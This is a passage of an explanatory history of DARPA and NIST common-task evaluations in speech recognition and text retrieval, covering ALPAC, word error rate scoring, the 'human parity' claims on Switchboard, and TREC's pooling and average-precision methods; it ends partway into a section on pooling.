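# Government Common-Task Evaluations in Speech, Search and Translation, and Whether Public Testing Speeds Up AI More Than It Reveals Risk

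## What is a common-task evaluation, and why did the US government start running them?

A common-task evaluation is a research competition with one defined task. Every group builds its system from the same training data, runs it on test data the group has not seen, and gets the same kind of score, under rules set by a neutral referee. Researchers also call it the "common task method", the "common task framework" or, less respectfully, a "bake-off". From the mid-1980s the US government ran such competitions in three language technologies: speech recognition, which turns recorded speech into text; text retrieval, the technology behind search engines, which finds the documents in a large collection that answer a request; and machine translation, which turns text in one language into text in another.

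Two federal agencies did most of the organising. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, called ARPA in some years) pays outside laboratories for research that the armed forces may one day use, and it funded most of these programmes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian measurement laboratory called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, usually acted as referee.

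The arrangement is now so common in computer science that it is hard to see as an invention. DARPA adopted it after about twenty years in which funders of language research had largely stopped trusting the researchers.

### How language research lost its funding

By the early 1960s the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded work on machine translation for about a decade and wanted advice on whether to continue. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee's report, covers the market for translators before it turns to machine translation. It put federal spending on translation at roughly $13 million a year. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators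 looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation bureau, had 4,000 translators under contract and used some 300 of them in an average month. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend large sums to mechanise a depressed trade of fewer than 5,000 people.

ALPAC concluded that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine or was about to. It used a strict definition of machine translation, which required useful target text produced from source text without a human translator or editor. After eight years of work, Georgetown University's project still needed people to correct its output in 1962, and the corrected version took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary human translation. The committee also had results from a reading test in which the American Institutes for Research gave people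 different English versions of the same Russian documents. In physics, readers of raw machine output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. When an editor had corrected the output, the gaps shrank to 3, 11 and 13 percent. One program printed several English words wherever it could not select one, so a list of seeds from a space-biology experiment included "onion/bow".

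Those losses are smaller than the report's reputation suggests. They were so damaging because human translators were idle and cheap, which left no obvious buyer for a worse translation that still needed an editor.

Two of the committee's asides are relevant to what DARPA did twenty years later. The committee wrote that the government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, and one member, John Carroll of Harvard, ran an experiment to develop one. Hutchins (1996), in a retrospective on ALPAC, considers Carroll's appendix as influential as the main report. In a footnote, the committee also dismissed several excellent machine translations because the experimenters had used simple or selected text.

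ALPAC did not recommend ending research. Pierce asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's science policy committee, passed the request on. The worry was that the report, read on its own, would also end work in the wider field. The report quickly damaged machine translation itself. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found projects at only a few American institutions, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA.

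In 1969, Pierce wrote about speech recognition, this time without a committee and much more angrily, in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research, reprints the best-known passage, in which Pierce compared the field's ability to attract money to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline and added, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor."

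Pierce's insults came with an argument, which Furui (2015) summarises in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, an essay that borrows Pierce's title. Pierce argued that people take in very little of a conversation by ear and supply the rest from memory and expectation. On a noisy train, native speakers of English can follow talk that fluent foreigners cannot. A machine for general speech would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, and nobody was close to building one. Pierce also criticised researchers' methods. The typical researcher built an elaborate system, it did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody could say afterwards what they had learned. Pierce called such work "an experience, not an experiment". A funding agency could address only this second complaint.

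Bell Labs stopped its research on speech recognition. According to Furui, it resumed the work only some years later, when a researcher named Itakura arrived on secondment from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

DARPA made one more attempt, funding a programme of "speech understanding" research from the early to the middle 1970s. The field was small enough that Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University both served on the 1971 study group behind the programme and headed Carnegie Mellon's contracts under it, according to KubeDojo's online history, *The DARPA SUR Program*. Reddy's student Bruce Lowerre was the main designer of HARPY, a system that followed many possible readings of an utterance at once and dropped those whose scores fell too far behind the best. This search method was sound enough that Carnegie Mellon's engineers were still adapting it in 1987, as they reported in DARPA's *Speech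 Recognition* (1987), a volume of workshop papers. But DARPA did not continue the programme, and Koch and Peterson treat it as the one interruption in a funding drought that lasted from 1970 to 1986.

Part of the trouble was that DARPA had no good way to tell whether its AI research worked. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed the agency's computing programmes in the early 1960s, believed in funding people rather than projects, and the agency kept this habit for two decades after him. According to a DARPA-commissioned history of the agency's 1980s computing initiative, quoted by Koch and Peterson, programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work, and grantees kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing one another in front of them. The managers judged the work by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

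### Who restarted it

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the new approach. Mark Liberman, a University of Pennsylvania linguist who once headed linguistics research at Bell Labs, credits Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager who came from the National Security Agency. Liberman says Wayne restarted funding in 1986 with a programme built to withstand the charge of glamour and deceit, and that no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time. Koch and Peterson, who interviewed DARPA and NIST staff and also had Liberman's account, say that another programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed the scheme in 1985, and that Wayne saw its potential and organised the first contest in 1987.

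The workshop records from those years favour Sears more strongly than Koch and Peterson do. *Speech Recognition* (Baumann, 1986), the proceedings of a February 1986 workshop in Palo Alto, names Commander Allen Sears as manager of the DARPA speech programme. Sears still held the post at the March 1987 workshop, where the first benchmark results were on the agenda. Wayne had certainly taken over by October 1989. Weinstein's *Summary of Session 9* describes Wayne presenting the plans for both the speech and the text programmes that month and pressing for common data, common tasks and objective evaluation. NSA staff attended the earlier workshops, so Wayne may have been involved before then, but Baumann names nobody from the agency. Most likely, Sears began the testing and Wayne made it DARPA's standing way of funding language research.

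The 1986 date is also a little late. Nine organisations were already working in the programme by February 1986, and a DARPA planning draft on performance evaluation dates from December 1985.

### How the design works

At the end of the 1986 workshop, Sears put David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards in charge of evaluation and data collection. Pallett had made the case for shared testing the year before in "Performance Assessment of Automatic Speech Recognizers", an article in the bureau's research journal. He argued that no test could yet fully characterise a recogniser, but that a well-documented test on widely available recordings at least gave other people a basis for comparison. A poorly documented test on recordings that nobody else could obtain, he wrote, provided little objective information. A laboratory that reports 95 percent accuracy on its own recordings may have picked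 clear speakers and a quiet room, and a rival that reports 85 percent on different recordings may have the better machine.

Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, modelled the programme's first rules on that article. Those rules put each part of the design into practice, though sometimes imperfectly.

The organisers first choose a task narrow enough to score. In 1987, the task was to transcribe volunteers reading aloud queries and commands about managing naval resources.

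They then collect examples of the task with the right answers, and give a share of them to every entrant as training data, which entrants use to build and adjust their systems. Texas Instruments recorded the sentences, and the bureau had trouble distributing them. NIST's staff recall in *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST* that the first magnetic tapes were often unreadable, and that they tried video cassettes and digital audio tape before settling on CD-ROM.

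The organisers hold back the remaining examples, called the test data, while entrants develop their systems. Otherwise a system could score well by memorising answers, and its score would not indicate how well it would handle a new speaker. The programme reserved about half of its recordings for testing. The two contestants, Carnegie Mellon and the engineering firm BBN, received their test sentences in the last week of February 1987 for a meeting in late March. Pallett forbade them to tune their systems by running the test items repeatedly.

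Even so, the training and test data were not fully separate, even at the start. The test recordings were new to the systems, but both contestants had the full list of 2,200 sentences, written by BBN, from which the speakers read. Pallett noted that in some cases the contestants' grammars, the rules for which words may follow which, fitted the entire list, including the test sentences. He also let entrants rerun the test items to compare algorithms, though he conceded that this amounted to training on the test and would limit the items' future use.

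In a common-task evaluation, an organisation that isn't competing is responsible for scoring. The bureau did some speech research within the programme but did not compete. At this stage it set the scoring rules more than it did the scoring, since each site could still use its own scoring software if it followed the common definitions and sent its results to the bureau afterwards. One definition required sites to count every test sentence in their percentages, including any their systems had failed to parse, so that they couldn't raise their scores by leaving out failures.

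Finally, entrants have to explain their methods. They documented their grammars, software and hardware, and met at a workshop to discuss their work, so losing groups could learn the winner's method. Koch and Peterson connect this requirement to Pierce's letter, which had complained that speech research produced no "simple, clear, sure knowledge".

The original proposal may have been to give the grant to the winner of the contest, as Koch and Peterson also write, but DARPA did not run the programme that way for long, if it ever did. Sears told the 1986 workshop that the programme was essentially cooperative, and that groups should adopt whatever worked, regardless of who had invented it. Fred Jelinek of IBM, a guest at the workshop, warned that researchers find this hard. In *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991), Wayne listed ten funded groups in spoken language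 alone, and thanked AT&T for taking part in the tests without funding.

### Accountability first

These evaluations began as a way to account for research money, not as a plan to speed up science. Koch and Peterson describe Sears in 1985 as a manager with a small budget and a risky subject who needed to show an immediate return. Liberman also says the scheme began as insurance against fraud, and that people discovered its benefits to research, such as quicker exchange of methods, only afterwards. One of his colleagues complained that formal evaluation was "like being in first grade again", but money was so scarce that most researchers went along with it. In Baumann's account of the 1986 workshop, the closest thing to a claim about speed is Sears's instruction that groups should not duplicate one another's techniques.

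The common-task format spread from speech to written text within a few years. Bates (1993), in *Overview of the ARPA Human Language Technology Workshop*, describes the meetings of 1988 to 1992 as a forum for DARPA grantees and for outsiders who joined voluntarily. According to Weinstein (1994), the speech and text programmes had grown close enough by 1993 that the agency renamed the meetings.

| Date | Programme |
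|---|---|
| March 1987 | DARPA holds its first benchmark tests in speech recognition |
| 1988–1992 | DARPA runs its Speech and Natural Language Workshops |
| 1989 | At the second Message Understanding Conference, systems fill in database entries from Navy messages |
| 1991 | The third Message Understanding Conference moves on to news reports; DARPA starts funding machine translation again, with evaluation methods still to develop |
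| 1992 | NIST starts TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a yearly test of search systems |
| 1993 | The workshops become the ARPA Human Language Technology Workshop |

DARPA wanted a way to find out whether it was wasting its money, and many of the people involved came to believe that the evaluations also sped up the research. That history matters again because governments, companies and outside researchers now publish tests of what AI models can do, including whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. Some people think these tests mainly inform the public, and others think they mainly give developers a target. The older programmes are the longest record of what public testing does to a field, and the question is how far that record supports either view.

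## How were speech recognizers tested, and how far did error rates fall?

Speech recognition has the longest run of scores of the three technologies. DARPA and NIST tested recognisers from 1987 to 2009, and in 2017 companies were still competing to transcribe telephone calls from a 2000 NIST test. Error rates fell a long way in that time, but the scores don't form one continuous series because the organisers kept replacing the test speech with something harder.

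### Counting the errors

Nearly all the scores are word error rates. A scorer compares the machine's output with a human transcript and counts the words the machine got wrong (substitutions), left out (deletions) and added (insertions). The formula in NIST's *ASR Metrics* divides the total by the length of the human transcript:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

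If a traveller says "show me flights to boston" and the recogniser prints "show me the flight to austin", it has added "the" and replaced two words, "flights" with "flight" and "boston" with "austin". Three errors over five spoken words give an error rate of 60 percent. The measure counts the lost plural and the wrong city equally. It can also exceed 100 percent, because a recogniser may add any number of words. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1988) gives figures typical of recognisers working without a grammar in October 1987: 78 percent substitutions, 75 percent insertions and 1.5 percent deletions, or about 155 percent in all.

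Before it can count anything, the scoring program has to pair the spoken words with the printed ones, and it looks for the cheapest pairing. A match costs nothing. A deletion costs the same as an insertion, and the two together cost more than a substitution. Otherwise the program might treat "austin" for "boston" as one word lost and another added, which would be two errors where a person sees one. Trying every pairing would take too long, so the program solves the problem for the first few words and builds on the answer, a technique called dynamic programming. If C(i, j) is the lowest cost of pairing the first i spoken words with the first j printed words, then

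C(i, j) = the smallest of C(i−1, j) + d, C(i, j−1) + d, and C(i−1, j−1) + s

where d is the cost of a deletion or an insertion, and s is the cost of a substitution, or zero if the two words match. Ties do not change the total. In the example, the program could equally pair "flights" with "the" and treat "flight" as the added word, and it would still count three errors.

The lowest-penalty pairing understates the errors of bad recognisers, because some of their wrong words line up with the right ones by luck. Melvyn Hunt, of the National Research Council in Ottawa, simulated a very poor recogniser and found that the method gave a deletion rate of 0.16 percent when the true rate was 26.9 percent. For a good recogniser, the estimates were off by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Marking each word's start and end by hand would have removed the bias, but Pallett records that the organisers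 thought this was not worthwhile. If anything, then, the early scores understated error rates, and the real improvement since is slightly larger than the measured one.

The laboratories did not at first score their systems the same way. A BBN paper in Baumann's 1987 workshop volume added insertions to the denominator, which would change the example's 60 percent to 50 percent. The systems also formatted words differently. Carnegie Mellon's printed "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus", and BBN's printed San Diego as two words where the official word list had one. The National Bureau of Standards collected scoring programs from four laboratories, combined their best features in its own program, and distributed it for the October 1987 tests. NIST's later scorer, SCLITE, became a standard tool in the field.

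The organisers still had to choose what counted as an error under the shared rules. From June 1988, the program stopped penalising confusions between words that sound the same, such as "two" and "to", when recognisers worked without a grammar. The organisers reasoned that sound alone could not separate such words. This improved scores slightly, though the recognisers themselves had not changed.

Chance also affects measured error rates. Boisen and Bates, in *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, estimated how much by treating each test query as an independent trial. With an error rate e on n queries, the standard error is √(e(1−e)/n), so a system that fails on 45 percent of 145 queries has a margin of two standard errors, or about 8 percentage points, either way. NIST's main significance test for recognisers can detect smaller differences because it compares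 two systems on the same speech. It divides the recordings into short stretches, subtracts one system's errors from the other's in each stretch, and checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce. A speaker who mumbles causes more errors in both systems, and the subtraction removes most of that effect.

### Who won in 1987 and 1988?

Koch and Peterson present the first two contests as the point when statistical methods overtook rule-based ones. In their account, a statistical system from BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon in 1987, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively.

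BBN's system, BYBLOS, used hidden Markov models, which represent each speech sound as a short chain of states. Each state has one set of probabilities for the acoustic patterns it may produce and another for which state comes next. In training, a program adjusts these probabilities until the chains fit a set of recordings and their transcripts, so nobody has to describe each sound by hand or mark where it begins. To recognise a new sentence, the program searches for the words whose chains would most probably have produced the sound.

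BBN had improved hidden Markov models by modelling each sound differently depending on the sounds next to it. This raised word accuracy from 76 to 90 percent in an early test on electronic-mail commands, according to *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989). John Makhoul, a BBN scientist, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had nevertheless dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering".

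Carnegie Mellon's entry in March 1987 was ANGEL, a largely rule-based system that the university's engineers described at that month's workshop. ANGEL first labelled stretches of sound as vowels, stops and so on, then matched the labels against a dictionary. More than 150 hand-written rules expanded the dictionary to cover the ways people slur words together. One let "Columbia" end in either "-bee-a" or "-bya". The system also attached probabilities to its labels.

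Statistical methods beat rules inside Carnegie Mellon as well as in its competition with BBN. Reddy, in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, describes two lines of work there during the 1980s, one based on engineered knowledge and the other on statistical learning. The second produced SPHINX, a system built on hidden Markov models that the university demonstrated in 1987. Its developer, Kai-Fu Lee, reported results on the DARPA sentences in April 1988, two months before that year's main test.

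The March 1987 result is also weak evidence, because BBN and Carnegie Mellon tested on different sentences from different speakers, and Carnegie Mellon reported about a month later. BBN's BYBLOS was trained on the voices it would have to recognise, while Carnegie Mellon's ANGEL had to recognise speakers it had not been trained on. *Continuous Speech Recognition Results of the BYBLOS System* (Kubala, Chow and colleagues, 1988) describes training on 28 minutes of speech from each speaker. Each test set held only 100 sentences, or some 830 words, so at an error rate of 10 percent chance alone could move a score by about two points either way, enough to produce a narrow win. Both laboratories also ran 90 sentences from three people who visited in person, which was closer to a common test but smaller still.

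In the October round, the bureau reused 40 sentences on which BBN's system had made mistakes in March, so that BBN could show its progress on hard cases, but nobody did the analysis.

The June 1988 round was the first to test speaker-dependent and speaker-independent systems on the same recordings, 300 sentences from 12 speakers. Researchers noticed that eight of the speakers also appeared in material that speaker-independent systems might train on, so they agreed on a standard training set of 72 other people. According to the archive notes in the LDC's *June 1988 Benchmark Tests*, this round was also the first to use a standard grammar, which BBN had written and Lee had used for SPHINX. The LDC, or Linguistic Data Consortium, distributes the recordings.

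SPHINX's performance by 1989 is more persuasive evidence for statistical methods. It recognised about 96 percent of words from speakers it had not been trained on, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. It had also come to use fewer rules. BBN's engineers had been surprised to find that their own system worked best with one pronunciation per word, because the statistical models already captured the variation. Carnegie Mellon removed SPHINX's alternative pronunciations on BBN's advice, and by BBN's account the system improved dramatically.

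That 96 percent accuracy depended on the standard grammar. A grammar's perplexity is roughly the average number of words it allows at each point in a sentence. *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, 1990) reports accuracies of 71, 94 and 96 percent at perplexities of 997, 60 and 20. The same system's word error rate therefore ranged from 29 percent to 4 percent, depending on the grammar. The refinements that Lee, Hon and Hwang describe in *Recent Progress in the SPHINX Speech Recognition System* raised accuracy to 82 percent without a grammar and 96 percent at perplexity 60.

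The low error rates on the naval task were measured on a nearly closed set of sentences, which the standard grammar also fitted unusually well. The grammar permitted every pair of words that could occur in the patterns behind the test sentences, and excluded all others. When people at a Navy laboratory recorded new sentences, most of those sentences contained word pairs that the grammar excluded. On independent sentences, BBN measured an error rate of 22 percent with this grammar, and 10 percent with a statistical grammar that treated unusual word pairs as unlikely rather than impossible.

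### Harder speech

DARPA used the naval task, called Resource Management, in seven tests up to September 1992. By then DARPA had begun to move from testing with speech read aloud to testing with spontaneous speech.

The first such task was the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), which began in June 1990. According to Price's *Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, the organisers collected natural requests by giving volunteers a problem, such as planning a business trip to four cities for a client who loves aircraft, and letting them believe that a computer was answering. One hidden person typed what the volunteer said, and another looked up the flights.

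ATIS tested understanding as well as transcription, so word error rate was not enough. Scorers compared the answer that a system retrieved from an airline database with a reference answer. The participants first had to agree on what the questions meant, such as whether a flight with a stop counts as direct and whether a snack counts as a meal. They made about 60 such rulings. Systems could also gain undeserved credit by returning everything in the database about a flight, so the organisers specified the most an answer could include as well as the least. They penalised a wrong answer twice as heavily as no answer.

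On that scale, Boisen and Bates put the error rates of the early 1990s between 18 and 55 percent. Results varied more between speakers than between systems. In February 1991, BBN's system correctly answered between 10 and 75 percent of a person's typed-out questions, depending on the speaker. Price pointed out that ATIS ignored any dialogue beyond a single question and reply, and that the needs of a common test sometimes conflicted with those of a well-designed product.

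Alongside ATIS, DARPA expanded the reading task. From 1992, volunteers read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*, with vocabularies of 5,000 to more than 20,000 words. The tests had begun to attract groups that DARPA did not pay. *Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* lists such groups from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom in late 1993.

Telephone conversation was much harder to recognize. In the Switchboard recordings, strangers talk about a set topic; in CallHome, people call friends and relatives. Speakers in both interrupt each other, trail off and slur their words. In NIST's autumn 1997 test, the best of six sites had an error rate of 35.1 percent on the second Switchboard collection, according to results tabulated by ISIP, a speech research institute at Mississippi State University. The best rate on CallHome was 53.7 percent, more than one error for every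 two words spoken.

Radio and television news was in between, with trained announcers but also interviews, music and poor lines. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate fell from 16.2 percent in 1997 to 13.5 percent in 1998, a cut of one sixth. The recordings differed between the two years, but the organisers drew half of the 1998 material from the same period as the 1997 test to keep the comparison reasonable. They also ran a contest for systems that processed a recording in less than ten times its length. The best of these reached 16.1 percent, about the same as the best system with unlimited computing a year earlier.

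For comparison, NIST found an error rate of 10.3 percent in the human-typed closed captions of a collection of news broadcasts. The best recognizers of 1998 were nearly as accurate as these hurried typists, although captioners often shorten what they hear on purpose.

These figures did not predict performance outside the test. In a 2000 slide, ISIP treated an error rate below 10 percent as acceptable and reported that systems typically did two to four times worse in the field than in evaluations. At that ratio, the 13.5 percent error rate on broadcast news would be 27 to 54 percent in use.

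### A slow decade, then neural networks

In 2002 DARPA started the EARS programme (Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text), and NIST began the accompanying Rich Transcription tests. "Rich" meant that the transcript should also show who was speaking, where sentences ended and where people stumbled. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on news and telephone speech in English, Mandarin and Arabic up to the autumn of 2004. From 2005 to the last round in 2009, the series covered only English meetings.

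Progress on telephone speech slowed in the 2000s, and researchers remember the decade as a plateau. The best systems still used hidden Markov models, and gains came from more recordings, better adaptation to each speaker and combinations of several recognizers. Some of the apparent plateau, however, reflects a lack of yearly official scores, because NIST ran no more Rich Transcription tests on telephone conversation after 2004. Just before neural networks took over, the error rate on Switchboard was about 14 percent, according to *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, by Saon, Kurata and colleagues. That is well below the 35 percent of 1997, even allowing for the 1997 calls coming from a different collection.

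Some systems in the tests had used neural networks for years. One system at the 1998 broadcast news workshop used recurrent networks, in which the output at each moment feeds into the next. *Integrating Neural Networks into Computer Speech Recognition Systems* describes how SRI International, a research institute in California, had also put networks inside a hidden Markov recogniser and obtained better accuracy from a simpler model. These hybrids did not replace the standard method, and some critics argue that the tests delayed the move to neural networks.

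Between 2009 and 2012, researchers replaced the mixtures of bell curves that most recognisers had used to describe the acoustic patterns of each state in a hidden Markov model. They instead trained a neural network with many layers to take in a short window of sound and estimate which state had produced it. They kept the hidden Markov model to string the states into words. *wer are we*, a volunteer-run list of published results, gives an error rate of 23 percent for the first modern network of this kind, in 2009, on a test of individual speech sounds, and 17.7 percent for a recurrent network in 2013.

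In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft ran a deep network on whole conversations, using calls from NIST's spring 2003 test. The error rate of a simple recogniser, which made a single pass over each call and did not adapt to the speaker, fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. The result, which convinced many people, cut errors by a third in one step, far more than usual. The government did not run this evaluation, but its eight-year-old test made the size of the improvement clear to others in the field.

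### As good as people?

On the Switchboard calls from NIST's 2000 test, the best error rate then fell from 14 percent to 8.0, 6.6 and finally 5.8 within a few years. Microsoft reached 5.8 percent in 2016 and announced "human parity". Its professional transcribers had made errors on 5.9 percent of words in the same calls. On the CallHome part of the test, the error rates were 11.0 percent for Microsoft's system and 11.3 percent for the transcribers.

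IBM doubted the earlier estimate of human error and measured it again. Its transcribers, working more carefully, had error rates of 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome. IBM's own system had higher rates, at 5.5 and 10.3 percent. Later in 2017, Microsoft reported 5.1 percent on Switchboard, matching IBM's transcribers, but no system had come close to them on CallHome.

"Parity" therefore depended on how hard the human transcribers tried and on which half of the test was considered. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021) note in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* that a considerable share of the remaining errors on Switchboard involve hesitations, filler words and the small sounds listeners make to show they are paying attention. When error rates are this low, a score partly measures agreement about whether to write down "uh". Researchers have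 since reached an error rate of 4.3 percent, but they acknowledge that most of the test speakers also appear in the training recordings.

| Speech | Year of result | Leading word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Management, read naval commands | 1987 | about 6.5% |
| Resource Management, speakers new to the system (SPHINX) | 1989 | about 4% |
| CallHome, calls to friends and relatives | 1997 | 53.7% |
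| Switchboard-II, calls between strangers | 1997 | 35.1% |
| Broadcast news | 1997 | 16.2% |
| Broadcast news | 1998 | 13.5% |
| Switchboard calls from the 2000 test | 2016 | 5.8% |
| Switchboard calls from the 2000 test | 2017 | 5.1% |
| LibriSpeech, read audiobooks | 2020 | 1.4% |
| *Wall Street Journal*, sentences from the 1992 test | 2021 | 1.3% |

Read speech is nearly obsolete as a test. The *Wall Street Journal* figure comes from HyperAI's *Speech Recognition On Wsj Eval92*, a public table of results. LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, later became the usual benchmark. Aksënova and colleagues point out that this is an odd choice, because few people need a machine to transcribe an audiobook when the text already exists.

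They also describe recognisers that did acceptably on LibriSpeech but produced repetitive nonsense when given a type of recording absent from their training data. Average error rates hide other failures, including large differences between accents. A voicemail system with a 3 percent error rate would be useless if the errors were all in the phone numbers, and most customers would prefer one with a 3.5 percent error rate that got the numbers right.

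Newer public rankings average over several kinds of speech for this reason. On the Open ASR Leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, the leading model in mid-2025 averaged about 5.6 errors per 100 words across eight English test sets. It made fewer than 2 errors per 100 words on clean audiobook readings and about 10 on recorded meetings. NIST's last test in its own series, in 2009, also used meeting speech.

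## How does TREC test search systems?

Search systems are harder to score than speech recognisers, which NIST could check against a transcript typed by one person. Someone would have to read the whole collection to learn whether a system had found everything useful about, for example, oil exploration near the Falkland Islands, and a second reader would disagree about what was useful. NIST's yearly search evaluation, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), deals with this using methods that British researchers developed between the 1950s and the 1970s.

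### Cranfield and the small collections

In 1957 Cyril Cleverdon, of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, led a comparison of four systems for indexing documents. The systems barely differed in performance. Searchers found 74 to 82 percent of the relevant documents with each one, and human error caused most of the failures, according to Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, a study that NIST commissioned.

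Cleverdon's method mattered more than the result. For a second experiment in the 1960s, the Cranfield researchers assembled 1,400 abstracts on aeronautical engineering, 225 questions of a sentence or two, and judgements of which abstracts answered which question. Researchers call such a package a test collection, and anyone who has one can test a new search method without recruiting users. The Cranfield team used theirs to conclude that searching on a document's own words worked at least as well as searching on labels assigned by expert indexers. Voorhees recalls in *TREC* that people at the time found this conclusion "preposterous".

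The convenience depends on some false assumptions, which UMBC's lecture notes *Test Collections* list: a document is relevant if it is on the right topic, all relevant documents are equally desirable, and the searcher's needs don't change while reading. Real searchers learn as they read, and they don't want many documents that repeat the same fact.

The small size of test collections was a more urgent problem. Gerard Salton, at Harvard and later Cornell, spent decades working on programs that rank documents by word statistics, but tested them on collections of tens or hundreds of documents. In the late 1980s he lobbied the managers of DIALOG, a commercial search service, to adopt some of these techniques. They were reluctant because nobody had evaluated the techniques on large collections. By 1991 the largest collection in common use still held about 12,000 documents. A few researchers had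 larger private collections, but outsiders could not check their results.

### Harman's collection

Donna Harman, a NIST researcher who had studied with Salton, had already built a statistical search system and run it on more than a gigabyte of text. In 1990 or 1991 Charles Wayne of DARPA, who also ran the speech tests, asked her to build a large test collection for TIPSTER, the agency's new text-processing programme. She delivered about 750,000 documents, some sixty times as many as the largest collection then in common use. They included newspaper and news-agency stories, computer magazines, government notices and abstracts of energy research.

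DARPA had ordered the collection for its own programme. Harman proposed releasing it to everybody and asked the agency to fund a workshop where any group could compare its system with the others. 22 groups took part in the first TREC in 1992.

The new collection exposed problems that small ones had not. A London group entered a system called Okapi, which coped badly with documents of very different lengths. The energy abstracts averaged less than a kilobyte each and the government notices about ten, and a long document contains more of every word, relevant or not. For the 1993 round the group devised a scoring rule, BM25, that corrects for this. In its usual form, the rule multiplies a weight for the rarity of each query word by

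(k + 1) × tf / (K + tf), where K = k × (1 − b + b × document length / average length)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and k and b are settings the designer chooses. Each repetition of the word adds less than the one before, and a longer document needs more repetitions to contribute the same amount. With the common settings k = 1.2 and b = 0.75, one occurrence in a document of average length contributes 1, and ten occurrences in a document ten times that length contribute 1.14. Many other groups adopted the rule, and Voorhees calls it a TREC success story.

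### One year of TREC

In TREC's original task, "ad hoc" search, systems run new queries on a fixed collection of documents. Paid assessors at NIST, most of them retired intelligence analysts, write 50 search requests, called topics. Each has a title, a one-sentence description and a paragraph defining which documents are relevant. For topic 351, "Falkland petroleum exploration", any document about exploration in the South Atlantic near the islands is relevant, but documents about exploration on the South American mainland are not.

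Groups receive the documents around March and the topics in late spring, and usually have six to eight weeks to submit results. For each topic, a system returns a list of up to 1,000 documents, most promising first. A full set of these lists is called a "run". Groups also declare whether a person helped write the queries, since a run that took days of human effort isn't comparable with an automatic one.

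The assessors make their judgements only after the groups have submitted their runs, so no answer key exists beforehand and no group can tune its system to the answers. This is stricter than the 1987 speech test, in which both contestants had the list of sentences the speakers would read.

NIST scores the runs in the autumn, and the groups meet in November to discuss what worked. NIST publishes every run, including those that scored poorly, with the name of the organisation that submitted it. NIST's *Call for Participation* for 2026 forbids advertising claims based on TREC results.

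### Pooling

A complete answer key for 50 topics and 750,000 documents would take 37.5 million judgements. At one a minute, that is about 300 years of full-time work.

TREC chooses which documents to judge by pooling, a method that Karen Spärck Jones of Cambridge and Keith van Rijsbergen of Glasgow proposed in 1975. They never found the money to build the collection they had in mind. For each topic, NIST takes the top 100 documents from each of a number of runs, removes duplicates, and gives the rest to an assessor. If 25 runs contribute, the assessor reads at most 2,500 documents per topic, which makes at most 125,000 judgements for all 50 topics. That many would take one person about a year, but the work takes less time in practice because systems find many of the same documents. The assessor marks a document relevant if any of it would be useful in writing a report on the topic.

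Pooling works best when the contributing systems differ, since each may find relevant documents that the others miss. In *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology*, Voorhees argues that no single organisation could build a test collection of the same quality, because the collection would be biased. If a company pooled only its own systems' results, the answer key would favour its methods.

### Scoring a ranked list

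Cleverdon's two measures are still the basis of the scores:

precision = relevant documents retrieved / documents retrieved

recall = relevant documents retrieved / relevant documents in the collection

Precision and recall are each easy to maximise alone. A system that returns the entire collection has perfect recall but almost no precision, and one that returns a single document very likely to be relevant may have perfect precision but almost no recall. Neither measure takes into account the order of the documents, which matters to anyone who reads the list from the top.

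Average precision takes account of order. The scorer goes down the list, stops at each relevant document, and notes the precision so far. Relevant documents that the system never returned count as zero. The scorer then adds up these numbers and divides by R, the number of relevant documents that exist:

average precision = (sum of the precision at each relevant document's rank) / R

Suppose a system returns two of three relevant documents, at ranks 1 and 3, and misses the other. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3, so average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3 = 0.56. If the same two documents had appeared at ranks 9 and 10, average precision would be (1/9 + 2/10 + 0)/3 = 0.10. In both cases, the top ten results have a precision of 20 percent and a recall of two thirds.

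The mean of this figure over all topics, called mean average precision, became TREC's usual main score. Every topic counts equally, however many relevant documents it has, on the reasoning that all users matter equally.

### What pooling assumes

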